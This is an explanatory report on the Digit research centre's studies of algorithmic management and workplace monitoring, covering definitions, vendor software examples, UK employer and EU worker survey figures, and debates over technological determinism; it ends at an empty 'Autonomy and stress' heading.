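# Digit's research on algorithmic management and digital worker monitoring

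## The Digit centre and the meaning of algorithmic management

The Digital Futures at Work Research Centre (Digit) is a British research centre that studies how digital technologies change work for employers, employees, jobseekers and governments. Some of its research is about algorithmic management, the use of software for management tasks such as drawing up rotas, assigning work, scoring performance and issuing warnings. It also studies the related practice of digital monitoring, the collection of data about workers or their work through digital devices. Ride-hailing and food delivery apps made both practices well known. Employers in warehousing, retail, call centres and office work also use them, often through additions to business software they already owned.

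The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funder of social science in Britain, set up Digit in January 2020 with about £8 million for five years, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Digitalisation and the Future of Work*. Jacqueline O'Reilly of the University of Sussex Business School and Mark Stuart of Leeds University Business School direct it. Its partners in the first phase included the universities of Aberdeen, Cambridge and Manchester, and Monash University in Australia. In November 2024 the ESRC awarded a further £8.3 million for January 2025 to December 2029. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How the UK's digital work ecosystem will evolve* (2024) lists Cambridge, Manchester and Monash, but not Aberdeen, as partners in this second phase, along with the Institute for the Future of Work, the Institute of Development Studies and FutureDotNow. The centre also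 took a new name, the ESRC Centre for Digital Futures at Work, but is still called Digit, according to the University of Leeds' *How are digital technologies restructuring work?*

Digit began with a complaint that Britain had little more than anecdotes to go on, and "anecdotes are not evidence", as one of its researchers put it in the University of Sussex's *Exploring the digital future of work*. Schulz, Valizade and Stuart found in *Missing Data* that existing datasets on employers held little information about human resources or the effects of technology on workers. In response, Digit surveyed 2,001 UK employers, and Stuart, Valizade and colleagues (2023) published the first results in *Employers' Digital Practices at Work Survey*.

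Digit publishes its work on this subject in several formats. The survey report *Missing Data* is a Data Commentary, a short piece about a body of data, as is *In search of digital transformation* (Stuart, Schulz and Valizade, 2024), which covers a second wave of the survey. Digit also publishes working papers, a blog and public datasets, including an index of protests by platform workers. Its more theoretical work appears in journal articles. For instance, *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work* (Joyce, Umney and colleagues, 2023) introduced a special issue opposing the idea that technology alone determines what happens to jobs. *Digital Dialogues*, a closing report on the first five years, came out in January 2025 (University of Sussex, *New report from Digit Centre on the digital transformation of work*, 2025).

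Digit's researchers also write for outside bodies, and those texts need a separate label because the client sets their purpose. One of them, *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* (Rolf, 2024), is the clearest treatment of the concepts by anyone at Digit. Rolf wrote it as a Digit research fellow, but for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and UNI Europa, a European federation of service-sector unions. Its definitions are useful even to readers who disagree with its advice, but it is a guide for union negotiators, and its warnings are written from the unions' side.

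### From ride-hailing to ordinary employers

The term algorithmic management is older than Digit. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced it in a study of Uber and Lyft, whose drivers work as independent contractors. The paper defined it as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions", together with the institutional arrangements that support them in practice. Later writers tend to leave out these arrangements, but they matter because a company can use star ratings to manage drivers only if it has a policy for acting on them, such as removing drivers whose ratings fall too low.

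The team, based at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and read 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 pieces of official company communication. They matched three features of the apps to three jobs of a human manager: assigning work, passing on information and evaluating workers. An algorithm offered each ride to a driver, usually the nearest, who had 15 seconds to accept it. A map shaded the areas where demand had pushed fares up. The apps also tracked passengers' ratings and the share of requests each driver accepted, and drivers with low figures risked a review or immediate removal. With these features, a few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Nineteen of the 21 drivers interviewed worked part time, so the study is better evidence of how the apps operated than of what it is like to depend on them for a living.

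In *Algorithmic Management*, a review essay that Digit did not publish, Wood (2024) credits the concept with undermining platforms' claim to be neutral technology companies that connected one set of entrepreneurs with another. A company whose app assigns work, rates it and removes people who do it badly is managing those people.

The 2015 definition does not limit algorithmic management to platforms, and Lee and colleagues mentioned warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery staff in their opening lines. Wood traces the term's wider use largely to *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), which reviewed research on algorithms as the latest area of conflict between managers trying to get the most out of labour and workers resisting them.

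Outside the platforms, the main change is in the human manager's role. Wood distinguishes three levels. In "conditional" systems, managers step in when the system prompts them; in "high" ones, the system runs without needing them; and in "full" ones, they cannot intervene at all. Most known examples are conditional, and ride-hailing is a rare case of the high level. An Uber driver may never deal with a human boss, whereas a warehouse picker or an insurance clerk has one, who may check a screen before giving instructions. Rolf divides the systems' output into instructions that go straight to workers and recommendations that go to their managers.

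In this sense, algorithmic management means using software to carry out management functions, either entirely or by advising a human manager. It does not require artificial intelligence. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025), a preprint from outside Digit, likewise includes systems ranging from rule-based logic to complex machine learning. This definition covers both a tool that suggests a rota and an app that can end someone's income, and some researchers doubt that one concept can serve for both. Any estimate of how common algorithmic management is will depend on which systems are counted.

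### Four functions

Managers "coordinate, direct, evaluate and discipline" workers, according to a list Rolf borrows from Crowley, Payne and Kennedy. Software can be used in all four tasks.

Coordinating means fitting people, tasks and hours together, as when a shop's software forecasts how busy Saturday will be and assigns shifts to match. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* reports that automated allocation of work, shifts or working time was the most common form of algorithmic management among the German and Spanish workers in a European Commission sample.

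Directing is narrower than coordinating and concerns what a particular worker does next. For example, a warehouse picker hears through a headset which aisle to walk to and what to take from the shelf. Rolf does not explain where coordinating stops and directing starts, and Kellogg and colleagues use only direction, evaluation and discipline, with no separate category for coordinating. The distinction seems worth keeping, because a nurse whose shifts are assigned by a computer can still decide how to do the job, while the picker has also lost some of that freedom.

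Evaluating means measuring how well someone works. In a call centre, software times each call and turns the timings into a productivity score, which a supervisor can compare with other workers' scores.

Disciplining attaches a consequence to the measurement. An employee who falls behind on a timed task may get an automatic warning. Kellogg and colleagues also count rewards and the replacement of workers as disciplining, so an automatic bonus for good sales is discipline in their sense, though not in ordinary English. Like the warning, the bonus gives the worker a reason to care about the measurement.

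One device often serves several functions. The scanner that shows a picker the next item also records when the picker reached the previous one, and that record can later contribute to a score.

### Collecting, analysing, deciding

People tend to use surveillance, analytics and algorithmic management almost interchangeably, but the terms name three separate steps. In surveillance, an employer collects data about workers. In analytics, a person or program analyses that data. In algorithmic management, the analysis is used either to decide what happens to a worker or to recommend a decision to a manager. An employer can stop after the first or second step.

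Survey researchers have had to separate monitoring, data analysis and decision-making in order to count each. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and Wright, 2025), a study of all 27 EU member states conducted outside Digit, treats monitoring and algorithmic management as distinct subjects. Digit's employer survey has one question on apps that monitor working hours and absence, and others on data analytics, which Stuart and colleagues define as the use of digital tools to analyse data that employers collect or acquire elsewhere. Employers who used analytics in human resources then reported whether it informed managers' decisions or algorithms served as decision-making tools.

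The separation also helps to distinguish people's concerns. Rolf's list of dangers includes illegitimate surveillance, a gap in knowledge between managers and workers, and decisions on pay or dismissal without enough human oversight. The first can arise as soon as an employer collects data, even if nobody looks at it. The last requires software that influences the outcome, so banning webcams would not prevent it.

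Three ordinary cases show how the distinctions hold up.

A digital time clock that staff tap with a card on the way in and out counts as digital monitoring because it collects data. Payroll software that adds up the week's hours also does some very basic analysis. Neither decides or recommends anything about anyone, and a supervisor who reads the list and speaks to a latecomer is managing in the old way with better records. The clock becomes part of algorithmic management only when software attaches a consequence to the data, for instance by docking 15 minutes' pay or prompting the supervisor to issue a warning.

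Rolf's example of a basic algorithmic system is software that counts each employee's sick days and schedules a review meeting once the count passes a threshold. If the threshold is eight days in a year, the employer collects the data (the absence record), the software analyses it by counting, and on the ninth day the software decides to call the meeting. A human manager runs the meeting and may conclude that nothing needs to happen, which makes this a conditional system in Wood's terms. It is still algorithmic management, even though it uses no artificial intelligence. If a clerk applied the same rule from a staff handbook, it would be bureaucracy. A clerk who knew that the employee had had an operation might overlook the ninth day, but the software calls the meeting every time unless someone has written in an exception.

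A machine-learning score that ranks staff is harder to classify. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. An employer might supply everything it had logged about several hundred former sales staff, including who met their targets. The program adjusts the weight it gives each item until its predictions closely fit those results. It then applies the same weights to current staff and ranks them by predicted sales.

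The ranking by itself is analysis, because it describes the staff and leaves the manager to decide what to do. If the software also marks the bottom tenth for a performance plan, that is a recommendation, and if it automatically routes the best sales leads away from them, that is a decision. In practice, these can be hard to separate. Briken and Taylor, whom Wood quotes, found that management at Amazon "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". A manager with fifty ranked names and ten minutes will probably start at the bottom, whether or not anyone calls the list a recommendation. An employer could therefore truthfully tell Digit's survey that analytics only informs its managers, even if its software has a good deal of influence over who gets into trouble.

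### Why a fixed rule can be open to workers

The sick-day rule and the learned score also differ in how much a worker can find out about them. Rolf notes that people devise the fixed rules, so workers can in principle see them. An employee with seven sick days, for example, knows where she stands and what two more would do. She can check the record and point out that a day of annual leave has been entered as sickness, or argue that absences due to a disability should not count. Her union can bargain for a threshold of twelve. They can do these things only if someone can state the rule in a sentence and a person chose the number and can give a reason for it.

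When a score is learned from data, there is often no rule that can be stated in a sentence and no person who chose it, because the weights come from fitting a model to past data. Rolf's example of a pattern that machine learning can pick up is a link between scores in onboarding training and the likelihood of staying in a job for more than six months. Such a link may hold on average, but it does not give a worker a reason she can respond to, and a model can combine a great many of them. A worker ranked 41st out of 50 cannot tell which entry in her file to check, or whether a correction would move her up or down. Her manager may not be able to tell her, since Rolf notes that managers often do not understand these tools well and that junior ones may not realise that an algorithm produced the figures in front of them. The weights can also change whenever the vendor retrains the model on newer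 data, so any explanation given last year may no longer apply.

Rolf calls such systems "opaque by design", which goes a little too far. Some learned models are small enough to fit on a page, as a table of points for five or six items. An employer could give staff that page, but would still have to defend the items.

A rule can sound simple and still be hard to check. Uber told the public that each request went to the closest driver. Lee and colleagues found that factors such as ratings and time logged in could also affect the assignment, that neither company would reveal the details, and that the app did not tell drivers why they received particular rides. One driver turned down a request from more than ten minutes away, thinking it was a system fault because three other drivers seemed to be right beside the passenger. Another had driven as far as 17 miles to a pick-up without complaint,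 because so few drivers were out that the request made sense.

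## How software directs and evaluates work

Uber drivers know that an app manages them, even if they do not know its rules, but a salesperson may not know that the large business system holding their employer's customer records can also manage them. In the report for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and UNI Europa, Rolf, a research fellow at Digit, used four products to show what this kind of software can do: Salesforce and ActivTrak for sales and office work, and Infor and Blue Yonder for warehouses.

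Rolf based the four cases on vendors' material: user manuals, help pages, a press release and images of dashboards. Rolf covered two warehouse systems because no single one offered both dashboards and manuals. Rolf did not interview anyone or visit workplaces for these cases, and does not present them as representative. They are good evidence of what a manager could do with the software, but they cannot show how often managers do it.

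### Sales and office work

Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep track of clients, leads and deals. It was the world's leading supplier when Rolf wrote, with about 150,000 client firms. Most of the data comes from ordinary sales work, such as which leads an employee pursued and how often, what discount the employee offered and what the deal was worth. A machine-learning model uses past performance and current leads to produce an "Einstein Prediction", a forecast of what each employee will sell that month or year. Managers can compare the forecast with the employee's quota and closed sales. They can also compare staff by the number and value of their deals, and investigate anyone who gives unusually large discounts.

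The forecast can work as a second target. Suppose an employee's manager sets her a quota of £30,000, the model predicts £40,000 and she sells £35,000. She has beaten her quota, but on the dashboard her work may seem to be getting worse.

ActivTrak measures time instead of sales. It logs which application an employee is using, takes screenshots and sorts activity into categories such as "social media break" and "using printer". Managers receive productivity reports, and an alarm can alert them to behaviour they want to stop. An employer can also connect ActivTrak to Salesforce and rank staff by productive hours per day, tasks completed per hour and total tasks completed. The software does not log work done away from the screen, such as an hour spent working out how to approach a difficult client.

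### Warehouse work

Infor and Blue Yonder sell warehouse management systems, which track stock and shipments and give workers their next task. Workers receive picking lists and directions through scanners, smart watches or headsets, and these devices send back data such as speed, distance and time. Managers receive an analysis of this data.

Infor's system uses the volume of goods an employer expects to calculate how much labour it will need, down to individual tasks, pallets and users. Managers can rearrange shifts to match. They can also see how regularly each worker finishes tasks on time, and how much of the shift they spend on "dynamic" activities such as loading, picking and packing, rather than "indirect" ones.

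Blue Yonder's system gives each worker two scores. A "utilization" score measures how intensively the employer uses the worker's time, and a "performance" score measures how quickly and efficiently the worker does each task against a set standard, the firm's average or both. The dashboard colour-codes the results for each type of task, from "exceptionally high" to "exceptionally low". Managers can use these results to choose whom to retrain or discipline.

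Rolf does not give the formulas, but simple ones that fit the description show how a score might be calculated. The figures here are invented.

1. A scanner tells a worker to put a pallet on a particular shelf. The worker scans the pallet, moves it and scans the shelf, and the system records the time between the two scans.
2. Over an eight-hour shift, the worker puts away 72 pallets in 360 minutes of recorded task time. The employer's standard is four minutes per pallet, so the job should have taken 288 minutes.
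3. The system divides 288 by 360 for a performance score of 80%. It divides the 360 minutes by the 480 in the shift for a utilisation score of 75%.
4. A manager sees the 80% in a warning colour, below most of the worker's colleagues, and decides whether to have a word, arrange training or begin disciplinary action.

Suppose that a broken-down truck blocked the aisle for 40 of the 360 minutes. If someone reclassifies those minutes as waiting time, performance rises to 90% and utilisation falls to 67%, although the worker has moved the same 72 pallets. A manager who has only the dashboard would have to ask why the work took so long, unlike a supervisor who saw the truck. *AI in Retail* (Verdin, Hunt and Rolf, 2025), a handbook for UNI Europa that draws on interviews with union representatives, reports that real targets can fail to account for such obstacles, including congestion in warehouses,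 spillages in shops and locked gates on delivery rounds.

### Additions to software a firm already owns

Employers can buy many of these tools separately, but Rolf cites research by Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs showing that vendors increasingly sell them as plug-ins for customer management systems or for enterprise resource planning software, which larger companies use to run their finances, personnel records and supply chains. Such platforms have used simple algorithms for at least two decades, for example to assign tasks and enforce deadlines. Machine learning is newer, and it benefits from being inside the main system because it can draw on far more data than a separate tool could collect. In 2023, for example, Salesforce was adding OpenAI's GPT technology to help staff with sales leads and scheduling. Rolf points out that the technology could read their emails and calendars alongside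 their performance figures.

This helps to explain why people may not know that the functions exist. When a company buys cameras to watch its staff, a union can ask who made that decision and why. But a company may never have decided to watch its staff if the scoring feature was added to a customer database it chose years ago to keep track of customers. Staff will have been recording evidence about their own work in that database since then.

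Rolf and Verdin and colleagues both write that managers may be unaware of these functions, but neither cites a survey of managers to support this. Rolf cites earlier research by Holubová on workers' lack of awareness. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that many workplaces introduce new algorithms or performance metrics without informing unions or workers. Jarc represents unions, but the claim is consistent with how firms acquire the software. Surveys can also miss these systems if respondents are unaware of them.

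### From classrooms to delivery apps

Rolf places service jobs on a continuum according to how much software manages the work. Software does little or no managing in public education and health care. In finance, law and information technology, it assists managers and workers, for instance by helping a lawyer search thousands of pages for a particular clause. Retail, social care, warehousing, contact centres and hospitality have substantial algorithmic management, and food delivery, ride-hailing and rapid grocery delivery have the most. Rolf adapted this scheme from earlier research, and it is a broad judgement about sectors rather than a measurement.

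How much software directs and evaluates a job depends mainly on whether an employer can break the job into small tasks that a device can record. A device can record a warehouse shift as several hundred scans. In a restaurant, software can track how long a server spends on each table and the value of each order. A school could count the worksheets a teacher marks, but that would not measure most of the teaching.

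The scheme seems to describe occupations better than whole sectors. Information technology is in the group where software mainly assists, but Rolf also describes remote support staff in that sector whose employers log keystrokes, take screenshots and compare productivity scores. Their position sounds more like that of call-centre workers. Employers in financial services also carry out extensive surveillance, but they monitor how staff handle sensitive data in order to comply with regulations. A hospital's telephone booking team could likewise be far from its surgeons on the continuum.

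### The harms and the evidence for them

Rolf worries more about illegitimate surveillance, faster work, unequal knowledge and poor decisions than about mass job losses. The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others.

Rolf relies on what the products can record to describe surveillance, while Verdin and colleagues add accounts from workplaces. A representative of the British union GMB described cameras in delivery lorries that monitor drivers for signs of tiredness. The union asked the employer to assess the risks to drivers' data, and the employer replied that it had done so but would not share the assessment. The union worried that the employer might later use data collected for safety in disciplinary cases. French authorities fined Amazon for excessive monitoring, and the company was appealing the fine when the handbook came out.

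The product cases offer little evidence that work gets faster. Manuals show that managers can compare workers' speeds, but not that speeds rose. Another GMB account in the handbook offers more direct evidence, though it is a union's description of one employer. In that account, pick rates (the number of items a worker must collect in a given time) pushed people to "90% effort", and the employer backed the rates with a performance management process. The handbook also cites high injury rates in Amazon's warehouses, but pace is only one possible cause of injuries.

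The case for unequal knowledge is stronger because the dashboards themselves give managers detailed comparisons. Rolf wrote in a blog post for the foundation that workers remain "in the dark" about how managers judge them. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Retail* (2022), an earlier report by Hunt and Rolf for the same two bodies, drew on five three-hour focus groups. Participants worried about what information the systems used and about the "scientification" of personnel decisions, in which a decision looks so objective that neither workers nor managers feel able to question it. The worker with the 80% score would have this problem if her manager treated the number as a fact about her and forgot about the truck.

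Rolf attributes poor decisions to four kinds of failure: buyers give systems impossible tasks, developers design them badly, systems run into unexpected problems in use, or vendors exaggerate what they can do. The main example is IBM's claim in 2019 that its Watson software could predict with 95% accuracy which workers were about to quit. IBM discontinued the product in 2021. Rolf also mentions Watson Health, a medical product that ran into serious problems in practice and was sold by IBM in 2022. These cases justify some scepticism about vendors, but a company can drop a product for commercial reasons, and a failure in cancer care is weak evidence about software that predicts resignations. A better reason for doubt is that 95% may not be impressive. If one employee in twenty quits in a given period, a program that predicts nobody will quit is right 95% of the time.

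Rolf's more general argument uses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Verdin and colleagues report that retailers assess cashiers on scanning speed and total sales but do not record the help they give customers. A cashier who stops to help someone does worse on these measures, which gives her a reason not to stop. Even perfectly accurate software would not reduce this problem.

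The same technology can also make work easier. A GMB interviewee told Verdin and colleagues that cameras on shop shelves were meant to reduce workload, because staff no longer had to count stock by hand.

### A hiring tool at Walmart

In a Digit case study, *An Investigation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Hunt and O'Reilly (2023) examined a new system for hiring hourly paid store staff at Walmart in the United States. According to Verdin and colleagues, the system's algorithm ranked applicants by their chance of staying in the job for 90 days.

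Between September and December 2020, the researchers interviewed seven head office staff who had developed or introduced the system, five store managers and human resources staff who used it, and two recent recruits. Most users worked with it as Walmart intended. The system sped up hiring and helped the company take on more people during the pandemic, and Walmart reported that fewer recruits left within 90 days. But some users did not trust the technology, and some of them did not use it as intended. Verdin and colleagues describe human resources staff bypassing its recommendations.

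The good results should be read with some caution. A sponsor assigned by Walmart helped Hunt and O'Reilly select their interviewees, and the sample included no rejected applicants. The improvement in turnover is the company's own figure, from a year when the pandemic gave people unusual reasons to keep or leave a job. A non-disclosure agreement prevents other researchers from checking the interviews. The reports of distrust are easier to believe, because interviewees chosen with the company's help had little reason to invent them.

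Verdin and colleagues worry that bypassing the tool could let human bias back into hiring. It could also have let a store manager hire a good applicant whom the model had ranked too low. Either way, the ranking's effect depended partly on who was hiring.

### Does the software get too much credit?

Joyce and colleagues think research on work pays too little attention to this sort of variation. In their theoretical article for Digit, published the year before Rolf's report, they argue that much of the literature treats algorithmic control as having powers of its own and neglects the relation between employers and workers.

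Joyce and colleagues define technological determinism as the belief that technology develops according to its own logic, combined with the belief that it then has fixed effects on society. Most researchers who study work reject the first belief, since they think employers' interests shape the design of platforms and other systems. Yet many still assume that software designed to control workers will do so. Joyce and colleagues reply that organisations work out how to use a technology after they buy it, and that workers' responses and resistance change the result.

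They also object to calling familiar practices "algorithmic". Kellogg and colleagues, for example, write about algorithmic rating, replacing and rewarding, but harsh firing policies and opaque pay are as old as capitalist employment, so they argue that software cannot be the basic explanation for them.

Joyce and colleagues' main example is New York's licensed taxis. Before the ride-hailing apps, the city made drivers install satellite tracking, which gave it data on their trips and an advantage in negotiations over pay. Compulsory card payments then sent fares through taxi firms and brokers, who could make unexplained deductions before paying the driver. Drivers for the apps have similar complaints, but Joyce and colleagues maintain that the changes to licensed taxis involved no algorithm and built on an existing imbalance of power.

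If algorithmic control had effects of its own, they should be fairly consistent. Kellogg and colleagues write of an "algorithmic cage", whereas a 2018 study by Wood and colleagues found high autonomy among remote freelancers. Joyce and colleagues accept that the kinds of work involved partly explain the difference, but complain that researchers rarely discuss it. In the special issue that their article introduces, Bisht and colleagues found that digital technology seemed to increase control over microfinance workers in India while job satisfaction rose, apparently because workers felt more secure and had higher social status.

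They conclude that research should begin with the social relations of work and follow a technology for years as people adapt it. For delivery apps, this would mean studying self-employed status, the commission on each transaction and the platforms' reliance on insecure workers, as well as the code. *The Limits of Algorithmic Management* (Woodcock, 2021), which comes from outside Digit, similarly criticises an "obsession" with the supposedly new role of data and algorithms.

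Joyce and colleagues were not writing about Rolf, but their criticism applies to the product cases. Rolf warns that vendors exaggerate, but relies on vendors' manuals to show how much power the software gives managers. Some of the conclusions also go beyond the cases. Rolf's summary states that the products generate recommendations for managers "including firing", but the closest example in the descriptions is a Salesforce function for judging whether an employee is still the "best fit". Rolf does recognise that managers may ignore the software's recommendations.

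The criticism is less fair to some of its other targets. Kellogg and colleagues do address the employment relation, since they build their review around the conflict between managers and workers. In *Algorithmic Management*, Wood also stresses politics and negotiation, citing research on German logistics in which workers, different levels of management and technology suppliers all influenced how firms used the systems.

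The best reply is that employers have always wanted to time, rank and replace workers, but software changes how much of this they can afford to do. A supervisor with a stopwatch can time only one worker at a time, and the worker will probably notice, while a warehouse system can time every pallet that every worker moves at very little extra cost. This argument doesn't attribute any power to the software itself, since the employer still has to want the information and act on it. But an account that mentioned only the employment relation would leave out an important change in how much employers can monitor. The taxi example also supports this reply, because the city's advantage came from data it could not easily have collected without the trackers.

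Joyce and colleagues agree that the physical features of a technology matter, but the two sides still disagree about how much the software explains. Neither a manual nor a few months of interviews can settle that. Following the same warehouse system for several years at employers with different staffing, contracts and unions would help, by showing whether the pace of work changed in the same way at each. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that technologies usually take longer to develop and settle into use than a research project lasts.

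## How common it is, and what happens to autonomy and wellbeing

Only 4% of employers in Digit's survey reported that algorithms controlled how work was organised, though about a third used apps to track working hours and absence. Workers in the EU report automatic allocation of shifts and tasks far more often, but they answered very different questions. The worker surveys also cover stress, which the employer survey's published results do not.

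### How Digit surveyed employers

OMB Research, a market research company, interviewed managers at 2,001 employers by telephone for Digit from November 2021 to June 2022. Interviews took 25 to 30 minutes on average. The largest group of respondents was general managers (34%), followed by human resources managers (15%). The sample came from Dun & Bradstreet's business directory and covered UK establishments with ten or more employees. The response rate was 35%, according to *Artificial intelligence technologies and employee pay in the United Kingdom* (Schulz, Valizade and Stuart, 2025), a later analysis of the same survey.

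Digit sampled employers by industry and size for 1,501 of the interviews. The other 500 were with large firms in industries where Digit expected to find more technology, such as finance and manufacturing. Those extra firms would have made technology look more common than it is, so Stuart and colleagues weighted the answers to restore the right mix. Of the 1,873 employers in the analytics comparison, 860 (46%) used data analytics, and weighting lowered that figure to 38%.

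### Algorithmic control and autonomy

The table shows the percentage of employers reporting each condition in Stuart and colleagues' results. The questions on control are about each employer's largest occupational group, such as sales assistants in a shop.

| Employers | Staff control their working time | Staff control how work is organised | Machines set the pace | Algorithms control how work is organised |
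|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | just over 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Digital adopters | 46 | 61 | 16 | 6 |
| Non-adopters | 34 | 61 | 11 | 2 |
| Use apps to track hours and absence | 37 | 58 | 16 | 6 |
| Do not use such apps | 39 | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| Largest group is managerial or professional | 56 | 63 | 13 | 2 |
| Largest group is in trades, routine or other work | 32 | 60 | 13 | 4 |

Digital adopters were about three times as likely as other employers to report algorithmic control, but their staff were also more likely to control their own working time. Since 94% of adopters reported no algorithmic control, the 46% figure for control over working time mostly describes firms without it. Comparing autonomy at employers with and without algorithmic control would be a more direct test, but Stuart and colleagues do not do this. The comparison would be rough, because only about 80 employers, or 4% of the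 sample, reported algorithmic control.

Of the digital adopters, 79% had invested in cloud computing and 59% in connected devices, but only about a fifth had invested in each of the survey's three AI categories (equipment, applications and support tools). A firm can therefore count as a digital adopter because it stores its files in the cloud, even if it has never used software to assign tasks. Schulz and colleagues use a narrower measure, which covers only AI equipment and applications, and report that one in five employers had invested in AI. That may be too high, because the first report's figures imply at most about 15%.

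Cloud computing might itself partly explain the extra control over working time, because it makes working from home easier, and home working was still widespread during the survey. Occupation probably contributes too, because managers and professionals have much more control over their hours, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap between the two occupational groups is 24 percentage points, so this occupational split could produce the 12-point gap between adopters and others only if employers with mainly managerial or professional staff were 50 points more common among adopters.

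Employers that used tracking apps reported almost the same control over working time as employers that did not, 37% against 39%. They were three times as likely to report algorithmic control, but only 6% did. Based on managers' accounts, most employers that collect data on hours and absence therefore do not seem to let software organise the work.

Algorithmic control was twice as common where the largest group of workers did trades, routine or other work, but the difference was only 4% versus 2%. Machine-set pace was 13% in both kinds of workplace. This is odd because machines should set the pace more often in factories than in law firms, so some managers may have interpreted the question loosely.

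### An estimate for 100 employers

The survey's questions on data analytics offer another way to estimate how many employers use software to help make decisions about staff. The calculation below is for 100 typical employers.

1. About 38 of them use data analytics.
2. Stuart and colleagues write that 45% of analytics users apply it to core personnel activities, which would be about 17 employers.
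3. A quarter of the employers that use analytics in personnel management apply algorithms as decision-making tools, while the rest use analytics to inform managers. A quarter of 17 is about 4.

The 45% figure is questionable because it looks like an average of separate uses. Among analytics users, 52% used analytics for assessing performance, 48% for working time, 47% for allocating work, 44% for rewards and 37% for recruitment. These percentages average 45.6%, but the share that used analytics for at least one of these purposes must be at least 52%.

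Using 52% in step 2 gives 5 employers. If all 38 analytics users apply analytics to some personnel task, the result is between 9 and 10. The higher figure fits the executive summary, where Stuart and colleagues apply "between one-fifth and a quarter" to all analytics users. The range is therefore roughly 4 to 10, though 5 is a better minimum than 4.

This is consistent with the 4% who reported algorithmic control, because an algorithm can be used to make decisions, such as screening job applicants, without controlling how anyone works. The survey also does not show how much the algorithms decide on their own. Stuart and colleagues note, on the similar question about business strategy, that the algorithms were not necessarily autonomous.

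### From employers to workers

All these figures are for employers, most of which are small. About 85% had fewer than 50 staff, 13% had between 50 and 249, and 2% had more. The population that Digit sampled contains about 260,000 firms with 23.7 million workers, an average of 91 each, so 100 firms would have about 9,100 workers on average. If the 85 small firms averaged 20 staff and the 13 medium-sized ones averaged 100, the two large firms would employ about 6,100 people, or two-thirds of the total. A practice found only at those two firms would appear in the survey as 2%, but could affect most workers.

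Large employers are also more likely to have the necessary data. Among employers with at least 1,000 staff, 89% used analytics, compared with 32% of those with 10 to 19. The share of workers under algorithmic control is therefore probably higher than 4%, though not everyone at a large firm does the same job. Focusing on the largest occupational group could also miss cases. For example, a supermarket chain would answer about its shop assistants, even if software directed every picker in its warehouse.

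Stuart and colleagues acknowledge that their findings present "very much a managerial perspective". A manager who can override a rota program may not think an algorithm controls anything, but the staff who receive the rota might disagree. Managers may also not know about scoring functions inside their business software.

The survey is also getting old. Fieldwork ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schulz and colleagues say the employer data were collected from January 2021 to September 2023, but that period may include the second wave. Stuart and colleagues found that 11% of the 1,150 firms in the second wave, conducted in 2023, had invested in AI in the previous 12 months. Firms with more than 1,000 employees were four times more likely to have done so. The first wave asked about investment over five years, so the two waves do not show a trend. The second wave's main results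 cover investment, skills and business performance, and do not update the figures on control. Digit plans further waves between 2025 and 2028.

### What workers report

The largest recent survey of workers on this subject is AIM-WORK, which Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues used for their study of the EU. Ipsos interviewed 70,316 working-age people by telephone between October 2024 and January 2025. The survey does not cover the UK, but it has the advantage that each question covers one concrete practice.

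Digital systems monitored the working hours of 37% of workers, and 36% used cards that recorded when they came and went. More intrusive monitoring was less common. Cameras monitored 14% of workers, employers tracked the internet use of 14%, and 11% reported that their keystrokes, screens or documents were monitored.

To measure algorithmic management, the interviewers asked workers whether automatic systems with little or no human input sometimes did things that managers usually do. Among the workers, 24% said such systems allocated their shifts or working hours, and 21% said they allocated their tasks. Smaller shares said the systems ranked them against colleagues (12%), gave them instructions (10%) or set their pace of work (5%).

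The monitoring figures are close to Digit's, though AIM-WORK surveyed workers and Digit surveyed employers. The figures for algorithmic management are much further apart, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. A worker whose rota arrives automatically through an app would say yes in AIM-WORK. Digit's survey would count the same workplace only if a manager agreed that algorithms control how work is organised, which sounds much more drastic. On the pace of work, Digit's figure is instead the higher one, at 13% of UK employers against 5% of EU workers. Digit asked about machines, which could include a conveyor belt, while AIM-WORK asked about digital devices.

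Differences between countries also make it risky to apply the EU average to Britain. The share of workers whose hours are allocated automatically ranges from 10% in Greece and Bulgaria to 32% in Spain. In Ireland, whose labour market is perhaps the most like Britain's, it is 30%. Workers may also underreport monitoring they do not know about. Only about half said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring.

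The spread of chatbots does not seem to have increased algorithmic management in the same way. About 30% of EU workers had used AI for work in the previous year. But among people who worked with both computers and mobile devices, those who used AI reported an average of 0.87 forms of algorithmic management, the same as those who did not. Workers whose only digital tools were mobile devices reported an average of 1.62. A worker who asks a chatbot to draft an email is not being managed by AI. Digit's survey may therefore be more out of date on AI use than on algorithmic control.

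Broader definitions give much larger numbers. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used algorithmic management, as did 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. But the survey counted any firm that used software for at least one of 15 purposes, seven of which were forms of monitoring. By that standard, the third of UK employers with tracking apps would also count.

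Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, also counts monitoring as part of algorithmic management. Its *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey 2024 and covers computer programs that monitor performance, allocate tasks and schedule work. *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers who say that a program does one of these things to a large extent or to some extent. *A new world of work*, which presents the survey's first findings, describes algorithmic management as "still limited overall", though already influential in certain sectors.

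Rolf cites COLLEEM II, an older survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It was designed to measure platform work, so it is little help in estimating how common these practices are among ordinary employees.

### Autonomy and stress

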